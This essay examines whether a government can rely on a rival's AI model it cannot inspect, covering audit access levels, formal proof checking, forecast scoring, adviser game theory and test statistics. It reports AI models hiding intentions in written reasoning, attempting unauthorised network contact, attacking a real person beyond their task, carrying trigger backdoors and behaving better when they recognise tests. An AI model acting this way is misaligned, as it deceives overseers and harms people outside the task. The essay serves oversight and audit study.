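# Whether a state can trust a copy of an AI system whose reasoning it cannot inspect

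## Receiving a copy of an AI system and what inspection would mean

A current AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its builder wants. Anyone who has the weights and the code has a working copy of the system. Some builders release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A government can therefore obtain a copy of a system that a rival built, and may want its advice, without being able to follow how the system gets from a question to an answer.

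Suppose a government runs such a model on its own servers while negotiating an arms treaty with the country the model came from. Officials give the model the draft text, their estimates of the other side's forces and the concessions they are prepared to make, and ask whether to accept the treaty. The model recommends acceptance and gives several pages of reasons that look sensible. The officials want to know whether those reasons produced the recommendation, and whether the model would have recommended a worse draft too.

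The supplier is the company or state that built the system and hands it over. The receiving state is the government that must decide how far to rely on it. The receiving state has the weights, the code and perhaps a short technical description. It usually lacks the training data, the engineers who made the decisions, and the records of which behaviour the supplier rewarded in training and what the supplier's own tests found.

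### The French Treasury's trial of Qwen

A similar case with lower stakes occurred in Paris in June 2026. The French Treasury, a directorate of the finance ministry, gave about 100 of its 1,300 staff a chat assistant for daily work, some of it involving confidential data. The assistant ran on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées*, the ministry kept the system offline, detected no data going out and found no backdoor (planted behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present). Several officials then reported slanted answers on subjects related to China. The ministry ended the trial on 23 June and switched to a model from the French company Mistral AI the next day.

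The public evidence of slant is thin. The ministry has not disclosed the answers that officials complained about. L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois* repeats a *Le Monde* quotation from a senior official, who called the choice of model extremely serious for the way officials advise the government on China's trade policy. He argued that software developed under the eye of the Chinese authorities necessarily leans China's way. He inferred this from the model's origin, and could have done so even if every answer had been fair. Earlier work by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which Clubic also cites, offers better support. In its study of Chinese models, Qwen showed the widest gaps between its Chinese and English answers, particularly on the Uyghurs and Tibet.

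France did not turn the episode into a general rule. A month later, its digital directorate began a trial of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the AI platform it runs for public bodies. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) quotes the accompanying warning that the model's answers may show some forms of censorship.

### What running a copy at home settles

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told local media in 2025 that he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on how to run the country (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). ChatGPT runs on an American company's servers. The company receives his questions and can alter or withdraw the model.

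*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the holder of a weight file can duplicate it, run it on its own machines and keep it indefinitely, and that the vendor loses control of the file once it ships. Ukraine has made freedom from vendor control its main criterion for choosing models. Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at its digital ministry, told Reuters in July 2026 that the government would favour models it can run itself, a policy that gained force when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut access to its strongest models. For now, Ukraine's public-services assistant uses Google's Gemini, which Google offers only remotely, and officials strip out personal data before they send a query. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (The Straits Times) also reports that Kyslyi does not consider a model's country of origin decisive, because "the model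 is essentially a commodity".

A state that runs its own copy offline can prevent the supplier from switching it off or reading the queries. It is much less clear that the state can trust the copy's advice, because disconnecting a model from the network does not change how it was trained. When the website of the US Federal Register turned out in September 2026 to be using Alibaba's Qwen for searches, the law professor Anupam Chander saw no immediate cybersecurity risk, but added that this depended on how Alibaba had trained the model, as The Straits Times reported in *US government website used AI search tool from China*.

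Sharma argues that with open-weight models, a country's lasting dependence is on future releases. A receiving state must therefore largely relearn what it learned from inspecting one set of weights when it installs the next.

### Four levels of access

What inspectors can find depends first on what they can access. A black-box test uses only the system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also examines or alters the weights and the internal activity they produce. An audit is an organised search for faults or hidden aims by people other than the builder. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to argue in full that black-box testing cannot support a serious audit. Its scheme, adapted to a receiving state, gives four levels of access.

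| Level | What the state's experts can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Put questions to the model, run test sets, search for inputs that make it fail | Internal activity; any assurance that the supplier has not changed the model since the test |
| Sealed copy | Run white-box analyses through an interface, as far as the supplier permits | Copying the weights; analyses the supplier refuses |
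| Full weights | Run any analysis, in private and as often as they like; retrain the model and watch what changes | Where a behaviour came from |
| Weights with training data and records | Search the data for planted examples; trace a behaviour to its source; read the builder's own test results | Proof that the records are complete |

Depending on which analyses the supplier allows, a sealed copy can reveal little more than queries would or nearly as much as the weights would. One way to seal a copy is to run it in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data neither party can read or alter. Enclaves are still awkward to use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they need every party online at the same time, so two rivals would have to keep cooperating throughout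 the inspection.

Researchers disagree about whether white-box access includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data as a separate kind of access, alongside source code and company records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in the definition of white-box access. By that definition, the French Treasury did not have white-box access to Qwen, even though it had all the model's weights on its servers. This matters because a receiving state's position is uneven in a way that ordinary audit schemes are not designed for. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and propose three levels in which access and information increase together. An outside evaluator of an American company's model tends to be short of all three. Two of the groups that examined Anthropic's Claude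 Sonnet 4.5, for example, had less than a week. A state that has downloaded a rival's model has complete access to it and can study it for as long as its resources allow, but has almost no information about how the supplier made it.

One argument against relying on queries alone is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The treaty adviser could answer ten thousand practice questions well and fail on the real one if the failure is triggered by a phrase that appeared in none of the practice questions. Testers also find mostly what they thought to look for, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists a similar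 concern among the findings of a joint report on Chinese models, warning that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box testing. They argue that an output is indisputably something the system did, whereas evidence from inside the system or from its training is harder to link to its behaviour. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat, work on any design and don't expose trade secrets. They propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which a presumption stands until the evidence against it passes a set threshold, much as in a court. This approach suits a regulator checking companies under its own law, but it transfers badly to the treaty case. A state that already has the weights gains nothing from protecting the supplier's secrets, and it has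 little reason to presume that a rival's AI adviser is sound. If it presumes the opposite, good answers alone will not overturn that presumption. Cen and Alur themselves accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions.

### Why the weights do not show the reasoning

With every weight in hand, the state's experts can follow the whole calculation as the code turns a question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into words. But the larger models have hundreds of billions of weights, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "favour the supplier". If the model has such a tendency, it is spread across many weights that also affect other behaviour.

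Full access still helps. Experts who have the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, while a black-box tester has to guess. They can train the model slightly further on a few new examples, which sometimes restores abilities the builder tried to suppress. They can also use interpretability research to try to explain the model's behaviour from its internal activity.

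Casper and colleagues illustrate what interpretability could add with the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples for or against this. With the weights, the auditor can train a small program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the predictions are no better than chance, that is fairly strong evidence that the model is not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The same check would be less help with the treaty. A model must register which government it is advising to be useful, so the program would almost certainly find that information, but this would not show whether it affects the advice. Analysis thorough enough to answer that for a whole large model was still an open problem when they wrote.

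Many current models also produce written reasoning, text in which they work towards an answer, and an official might take this for the missing explanation. It is another output of the same arithmetic, and it need not reflect what determined the answer. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, a potential competitor of Alibaba's, reported on a test in which it had asked a new Qwen model to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model's written reasoning stated that it would use no external tools. It then tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, and only the restrictions of the test environment stopped it. (A download, in other words, does not isolate a model; the receiving state has to do that itself.)

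It is harder to tell what the attempt meant. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought the model had probably learned the behaviour in training, from practice tasks that saved files to Alibaba's own cloud. They also objected that Cohere, in its follow-up, had typed the start of a network command for the model to complete, which steers the model towards the behaviour and does not measure how often it occurs unprompted. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang agreed that intention is very hard to assign. Someone with the fourth level of access, which includes Alibaba's training tasks, could check whether the tasks contained those addresses.

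### Competence, honesty and loyalty

Suppose the treaty caps missile launchers but not spare missiles, and the model's advice does not reveal the gap. The model may have missed it, which is a failure of competence. Or it may have registered the gap in its internal computation but told the officials there was none, which is a failure of honesty. Or every sentence in the advice may be true, with the gap left out because leaving it out favours the supplier's government, which is a failure of loyalty. Researchers call a model's concealed tendency to serve a particular person, company or state a hidden loyalty. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that even in ordinary use, an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area also leaves it to the chatbot to settle what to show and what to omit.

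All three failures look the same in a single brief, but they should differ over many cases. An incompetent adviser's mistakes should fall on both sides, while a disloyal one's should lean one way and cluster where the supplier has something at stake. Even a consistent lean does not prove that anyone planned it, though. Annabelle Blangero, a responsible AI consultant quoted by Clubic on the French case, said that every model has biases and that developers can add some of them deliberately. An official reading one brief may not care where a lean came from, but anyone trying to predict the next brief should care a good deal. A lean that came from the training data will probably show up in tests on similar subjects, while a planted one may not appear until a case that matters.

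### Reliance and trust

Whether a state can trust such a system depends on what "trust" means. *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 paper by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes trust from reliance. Baier observes that after someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there: "We can still rely where we no longer trust." To rely on someone is to count on their habits, fear or interest in profit, all of which are compatible with ill will. To trust them is to count on their good will, and so to accept that they could do harm while not expecting them to. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. They would have been disappointed, but not betrayed, if he had slept in.

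Baier was writing about people, and a receiving state does not have to decide whether a model can have good will. It can aim for reliance, which is more modest and which inspection could support. Reliance is still more demanding here than it was for Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his daily walk partly because nobody had arranged for him to miss it when they most needed to know the time. A rival supplier might have arranged for the model to fail in this way. The state therefore needs more than a record of good behaviour. It needs some grounds for thinking that nobody designed the model to behave well until a critical moment and then fail.

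Baier also analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one party trusts another with a particular thing, usually leaving it some discretion in how to look after that thing. Reliance has the same structure, so a state can consider separately each task for which it relies on an AI system. The French Treasury used Qwen both to transcribe speech and to assist officials whose work included advice on China. Anyone who doubts a transcript can check it against the recording, but the officials had only their own sense that something was wrong to go on when judging the advice.

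## Advice that can be checked without trusting its source

Mathematics allows a much stronger check than comparing a transcript with its recording. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

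No human could read all the code in Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Yet one day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did not need to know how Claude had found it or to trust Anthropic.

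### How a small program checks a very large proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as an expression that has to meet it. For example, to apply the theorem that every number divisible by 4 is even to the number 12, the writer has to supply a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, computes what the supplied expression proves and compares this with what the theorem requires, without using any information about the writer's identity or motives. If the two match, the kernel accepts "12 is even", and later steps can build on it. If the expression proves only that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel rejects the step.

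Lean expands the 17 million lines into complete expressions with every step filled in, and the kernel checks those expressions rather than the original lines. Everything Claude did counts as part of the search for a proof, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a reader can ignore any bugs in that search because the kernel examines only what the search produced.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted the expanded proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download on the day of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted all 1,468,418 of the proof's definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Sutherland also gives a digital fingerprint of the file, so a mathematician in any country can confirm that she has the same one and run the check herself. He ran his checks with Claude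 Code, a tool made by the company whose proof he was checking. A suspicious government might discount his results for that reason, but it needs only some computer time to run the checks itself.

### What a reader of the proof still has to trust

Someone who accepts the result this way still trusts the checking program, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem.

In July 2026 the checking program, Lean's official kernel, accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) traces the failure to a missing check in the kernel, which let a malformed expression through. The same file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently,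 because of a second, unrelated bug. A bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but an invalid proof can still pass both if each has a different bug that lets it through.

Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, and the Lean Language Reference lists that fix in the release line that Alpöge's proof uses. The Riemann proof also passed more checkers than the Collatz file had, including two with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, includes ones written in Rust, C++, Haskell, C# and other languages. A government that distrusts all of them can write its own, since the kernel is small enough for outsiders to reimplement.

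A proof file can also harm the computer that builds it, because Lean code can carry out arbitrary actions during the build. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends building the proof inside a sealed environment, exporting it as inert data and checking the data outside. The Lean community did this with the Riemann proof, and a state that receives a proof from a rival should do the same.

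The axioms are easier to check. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any gap in the proof appears as an extra axiom. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians readily accept.

A flawless proof of the wrong theorem would pass every check described so far, so a reader still has to check the formal statement. Here it fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires one.) A reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function that the statement uses. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, when it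 was already in Lean's public library. Two separate tools confirmed that the proof ends in exactly that statement.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem. But any reader who took the Lean check as a guarantee of the paper was relying on an argument that no program had checked.

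### Code and repairs

Governments can use the same method to establish that software does what its specification requires. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated working cryptographic code into Lean and had AI systems write the proofs that it was correct. A mistaken or dishonest AI system might have failed to produce a proof, but Lean's kernel checked every one and would have rejected any that was invalid. A ministry could accept encryption software from a rival's model if it checked the proofs this way and read the specification closely.

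Reading the specification is the hard part. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three errors in a cryptographic library that another firm, Cryspen, had formally verified. Two were in the mathematical specification, and a proof can't catch those because it shows only that the code matches the specification. The two firms were in a bitter public dispute at the time, but anyone can confirm errors of this sort.

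AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program in the Lean language, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how another AI agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which no proof covered, and a memory fault in the underlying software that every Lean program uses.

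The memory fault also shows how a state can check a bug report and its repair without a formal proof. Five lines of code trigger the fault, so anyone can run them and see it, whether or not they trust the AI agent that found it. They can run the same lines again after applying a repair, but this check is weaker because it shows only that those lines no longer trigger the fault. The repair could have created another way to trigger it, so engineers still have to read the change. They can do this if the change is short, and they can refuse it if it is longer than the fault seems to need.

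### Forecasts that can be scored later

A state can score an adviser's forecast only once the outcome is known. The usual method is the Brier score. If the adviser gives an event a probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If the true chance is *q*, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an adviser that wants a good score does best to report the probability it believes.

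In a forecasting contest, several advisers answer the same questions by the same deadline, and the organisers compare their scores once the outcomes are known. A receiving state could enter the rival's model against its own analysts and against models from other countries. Because all of them would answer the same questions, the state could compare their accuracy without knowing how hard the questions were.

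Small distortions, however, take a long time to detect. Suppose the model always reports a 20% chance that its supplier's government will break a commitment when the true chance is 30%. By the formula, its expected score is only 0.01 per question worse than an honest forecaster's, while the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question. The state would need about 340 independent questions before the expected gap reached twice its standard error.

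Many of the most important forecasts are conditional. Suppose the treaty adviser predicts that if the government rejects the treaty, the other side will deploy 50 more missiles within two years. If the government signs, nobody can check that prediction.

### Strategic advice and the CSIS benchmark

The same problem is worse for the recommendation to sign. If five quiet years follow, the treaty may have caused them, or the state might have had five quiet years and better terms by rejecting it. The officials see only what follows the choice the state made, so they can't compare the two. They may also disagree about how much risk a better bargain would have been worth, and no outcome can settle that.

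Researchers can still measure which way a model tends to lean. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a study by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or rush troops into the disputed area. The researchers filled in different pairs of countries, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico, to produce 66,473 questions. They put these to seven models and counted the answers.

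The models differed most on escalation, the only subject where their differences were statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o leaned away from force, while Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards it. When the only options were force and no force, Qwen2, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

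Qwen2, a Chinese model, recommended force to Washington more readily than to Beijing, but so did two American models. A later version of the study, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A tendency that American and Chinese models share is poor evidence of loyalty to either government, though an American official might see hidden loyalty in the Qwen2 result alone. Jensen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the tendency comes from the training data. Models from the same company can also differ in how hawkish they are, since Llama 3.1 8B chose force far more often than its larger sibling.

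The measured lean also depends partly on which options the models were given. Gemini was among the more escalatory models when it had two options, but it mostly chose a threat of force when the researchers added that as a middle course. The scenarios also differed between countries, although the results barely changed when the researchers kept only the scenarios common to all five major powers. They tested the models only in English, and the figures describe models from 2024, which newer ones have replaced.

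Above all, the benchmark has no correct answers, as Jensen and colleagues stress. Suppose force was the best choice in 30 of the 100 escalation scenarios. A model that recommended it 30 times would look perfectly balanced even if it had picked the wrong 30. An official who knows that an adviser is hawkish compared with others can treat its calls for force with more caution, as ministers do with a hawkish general, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much caution is right. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that the two leaders should discuss common benchmarks for crisis management. Common benchmarks could help the two governments agree on how their models behave, which is easier than agreeing on how the models should behave.

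Swapping countries may be more useful to a receiving state than the published scores. Officials could give the treaty adviser a draft, then the same draft with the two sides' names and forces exchanged. If it recommends acceptance whenever the supplier's country gets the better terms, they have found a bias toward the supplier that bears directly on their decision.

### True statements that leave something out

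These checks apply only to what the adviser states, so they cannot detect what it leaves out. Suppose the treaty adviser makes 40 claims about launcher numbers, missile ranges and inspection dates, and officials confirm every one. It could even supply a formal proof that the treaty text limits each side to 200 launchers. The brief could still omit the spare missiles that a crew could use to reload those launchers, and a rule that confined the model to checkable work would allow it.

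A dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, shows how correct mathematics can leave a false impression. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The physicists vetting the work later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, objects that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem expressly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. The post is angry, but its objection does not depend on a mistake in the proof. It complains that the announcement left out how the theorem differs from the prize problem, and that newspapers then repeated the larger claim.

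Lean's procedure for untrusted proofs suggests a partial remedy. The person who wants the proof first writes down the exact statement to be proved, and the software rejects a proof of anything else. Officials can likewise write their questions before the model sees the treaty, and insist on an answer to each. If they ask "How many missiles may each side keep in storage?", they can check the answer against the text. Somebody has to think of asking about storage, but whoever does need not be trustworthy. A second model from another supplier, or even a political opponent of the treaty, could point out the missing clause, and anyone could then confirm the gap by reading the draft.

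## What a record of good advice can show

Officials cannot check much of what a treaty adviser tells them, so they may rely on its record. If a model has advised well for two years, it seems reasonable to listen to it again, though how reasonable depends partly on what the supplier wants. Economists have studied that problem with human advisers for decades.

### Advice from an interested party

The basic result comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows a number that the decision-maker does not, and sends a message about it. The decision-maker then acts, and the action determines how well both of them do. Their interests only partly overlap.

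For example, suppose the other side has between 0 and 100 missiles in storage, with every number equally likely, and only the adviser knows the figure. The state wants to build one interceptor per missile, and its loss is the square of the difference between the two numbers. The adviser's supplier wants the state slightly under-protected, so the adviser's ideal is 10 fewer interceptors than missiles. If the state believed exact figures, the adviser would report 10 missiles too few. A state that knew this would add 10 back, the adviser would then subtract 20, and before long the state could learn nothing from exact figures.

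A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the adviser reveals only whether the number of missiles is above or below 70. The state builds 35 interceptors if it hears "below" and 85 if it hears "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. When there are exactly 70 missiles, the adviser would like 60 interceptors, which is 25 away from either choice. With fewer missiles the adviser prefers the state to build 35, and with more it prefers 85, so it never gains by lying.

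Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of games of this kind, the adviser reveals only the interval that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in their published proof, and the theorem stands. The intervals shrink as interests converge. If the supplier wanted only 2 interceptors fewer, the adviser could credibly distinguish up to five intervals, and if it wanted 25 fewer it could convey nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser with the same interests as the listener can reveal everything, while advice from one with directly opposed interests is worth no more than babbling.

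### Friends, enemies and the value of waiting

In the missile example the state knows how far the adviser's interests differ from its own, but a government that holds a rival's model doesn't know whether its adviser's interests differ at all. Sobel (1985) studied this harder case in *A Theory of Credibility*. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge the adviser only by how earlier advice turned out, and some decisions matter more than others.

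A game with two questions, much simpler than Sobel's, shows how an enemy behaves. The first question is worth 1 point and the second 10. The state gains the points if it relies on true advice, loses them if it relies on false advice, and gets nothing if it ignores the advice. An adviser who is a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains whatever the state loses. The state starts 60% confident that the adviser is a friend, learns after each question whether the advice was true, and stops listening after a lie.

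An enemy that lies at once gains 1 point and then nothing. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1 point and then gains 10 by lying, for a total of 9, so it tells the truth first. The state has now seen a correct answer, but a friend and an enemy would both have given it, so the state's confidence should still be 60%. Relying on the second answer is a sensible bet, with an expected gain of 2 points, but it has a 40% chance of going badly. A longer record may not help. If fifty 1-point questions came before one worth 200, an enemy would answer all fifty truthfully, and the state's confidence would still be 60%.

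An enemy that tells the truth loses the points at stake when it could have gained them by lying, so it ends up worse off by twice the stake. It will do this only if it expects to gain more than that later. If the first question were worth 6 points instead of 1, lying at once would bring an enemy 6 points, while waiting would bring only 4. An enemy would then lie immediately, so a correct answer would prove that the adviser was a friend. A record is informative when it includes questions on which an enemy would have wanted to lie.

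A more suspicious state does learn something from the 1-point question. If its confidence starts at 30%, an enemy can't always answer the first question truthfully and wait to lie on the second, because the state would ignore the second answer. In equilibrium, the enemy lies on the first question four times in seven. A correct answer then raises the state's confidence to 50%. At that level, relying on the second answer is as good for the state as ignoring it, and the state relies on it one time in five. This fits Sobel's conclusion that people become credible by being consistently accurate, and that they sometimes benefit from exploiting that reputation.

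Even if the AI model does not scheme, a hostile supplier could have trained it to answer well except on treaties involving the supplier's country. But a supplier that hopes to provide the next ten releases may have good reason not to tamper with this one, because it would be risking its reputation. Sobel's theory explains how such long-term dealings can be honest without a binding contract.

Unlike Sobel's listener, the state often cannot tell afterwards whether strategic advice was good, so an enemy might lie repeatedly without losing its audience. But the state can run its copy as often as it likes with no memory carried over, which Sobel's listener cannot do. Officials can write an imaginary treaty, deliberately leave out the limit on spare missiles, and see whether the model points this out. If the model cannot distinguish the imaginary treaty from a real one, it has to treat them alike,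 so a disloyal model will give itself away by not mentioning the omission.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Say the officials write 3,000 such tests and the model passes every one. If it fails a fraction *p* of the time, its chance of passing all 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% for a failure rate of 0.1% and smaller for any higher rate, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests.

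This gives a busy ministry modest assurance. If it asks 1,000 questions a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means about one bad answer a year, and the ministry cannot tell from the rate which answer is bad.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the officials wrote 30 treaties and produced 100 versions of each by changing the names of the countries, a model that handles one version will probably handle the other 99. The officials may then have only about 30 independent tests, which would put the bound near 10%.

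Most importantly, the bound applies only to questions from the same population as the tests. A model that gives bad advice when it sees a trigger phrase has a 99.7% chance of passing all 3,000 tests if only one test question in a million would contain the phrase. The bound would still be correct, since the model's failure rate on questions like those in the tests is below 0.1%. But the supplier's negotiators could put the phrase in the draft treaty, and the model would then give bad advice about it.

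The populations can also differ without anyone planning it. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the episode in simulation, adding more and more evidence to the model's notes that the target was real. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. Someone who tested the model only by asking it questions would have recorded good judgement and missed the attacks.

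### How far a passed test should reduce suspicion

The officials also want to know how likely it is that the supplier has compromised the system, which is different from how often the system fails. To estimate this, they have to start with some prior suspicion. If the suspicion is 10%, then out of 1,000 systems, 100 are compromised and 900 are sound. This example assumes that a sound system always passes the tests.

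Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are compromised, and all 900 sound ones pass the tests. If compromised systems pass 99% of the time, 99 of the 999 systems that pass are compromised, or 9.9%, barely below the original 10%. If they pass only 20% of the time, 20 of the 920 that pass are compromised, or about 2.2%.

| Suspicion before the tests | After a pass, if compromised systems pass 99% of the time | After a pass, if compromised systems pass 20% of the time |
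|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 16.7% |

This calculation does not include the number of questions. Asking ten times as many helps only if it makes a compromised system more likely to fail, and 30,000 questions without the trigger phrase barely raise that chance. A second set of tests would reduce the 2.2% to about 0.4% if it caught 80% of the compromised systems that passed the first. It may well catch fewer, because whatever got those systems through the first set could also get them through the second.

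A perfect score can even be slight evidence that a system is compromised. If sound systems fail 10% of the time through honest mistakes, while compromised ones fail only 1% of the time because their builder prepared them for the tests, a pass raises the probability that a system is compromised from 10% to 10.9%.

The hard part is knowing whether the pass rate for compromised systems is closer to 20% or 99%. Researchers can estimate it by planting hidden aims in models and counting how often auditors find them, though a rival may be better at hiding aims than the researchers are.

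### Models that recognise tests

That pass rate depends heavily on test recognition, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Anyone who predicts a model's behaviour from tests assumes that the model follows much the same policy, or rule for turning inputs into actions, in tests and in real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that test recognition weakens this assumption. If the model can detect cues that distinguish the two settings, a sound model and one that behaves well only under observation can give identical test results, and more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart.

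Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI released on 2 December 2026, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for earlier models with written reasoning, 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, but the tests were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

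These figures count only what models write, and models can notice much more than they write. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also now solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes.

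Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by examining internal activity. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

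A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if the model behaves differently as a result, and some experiments suggest that this happens. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it.

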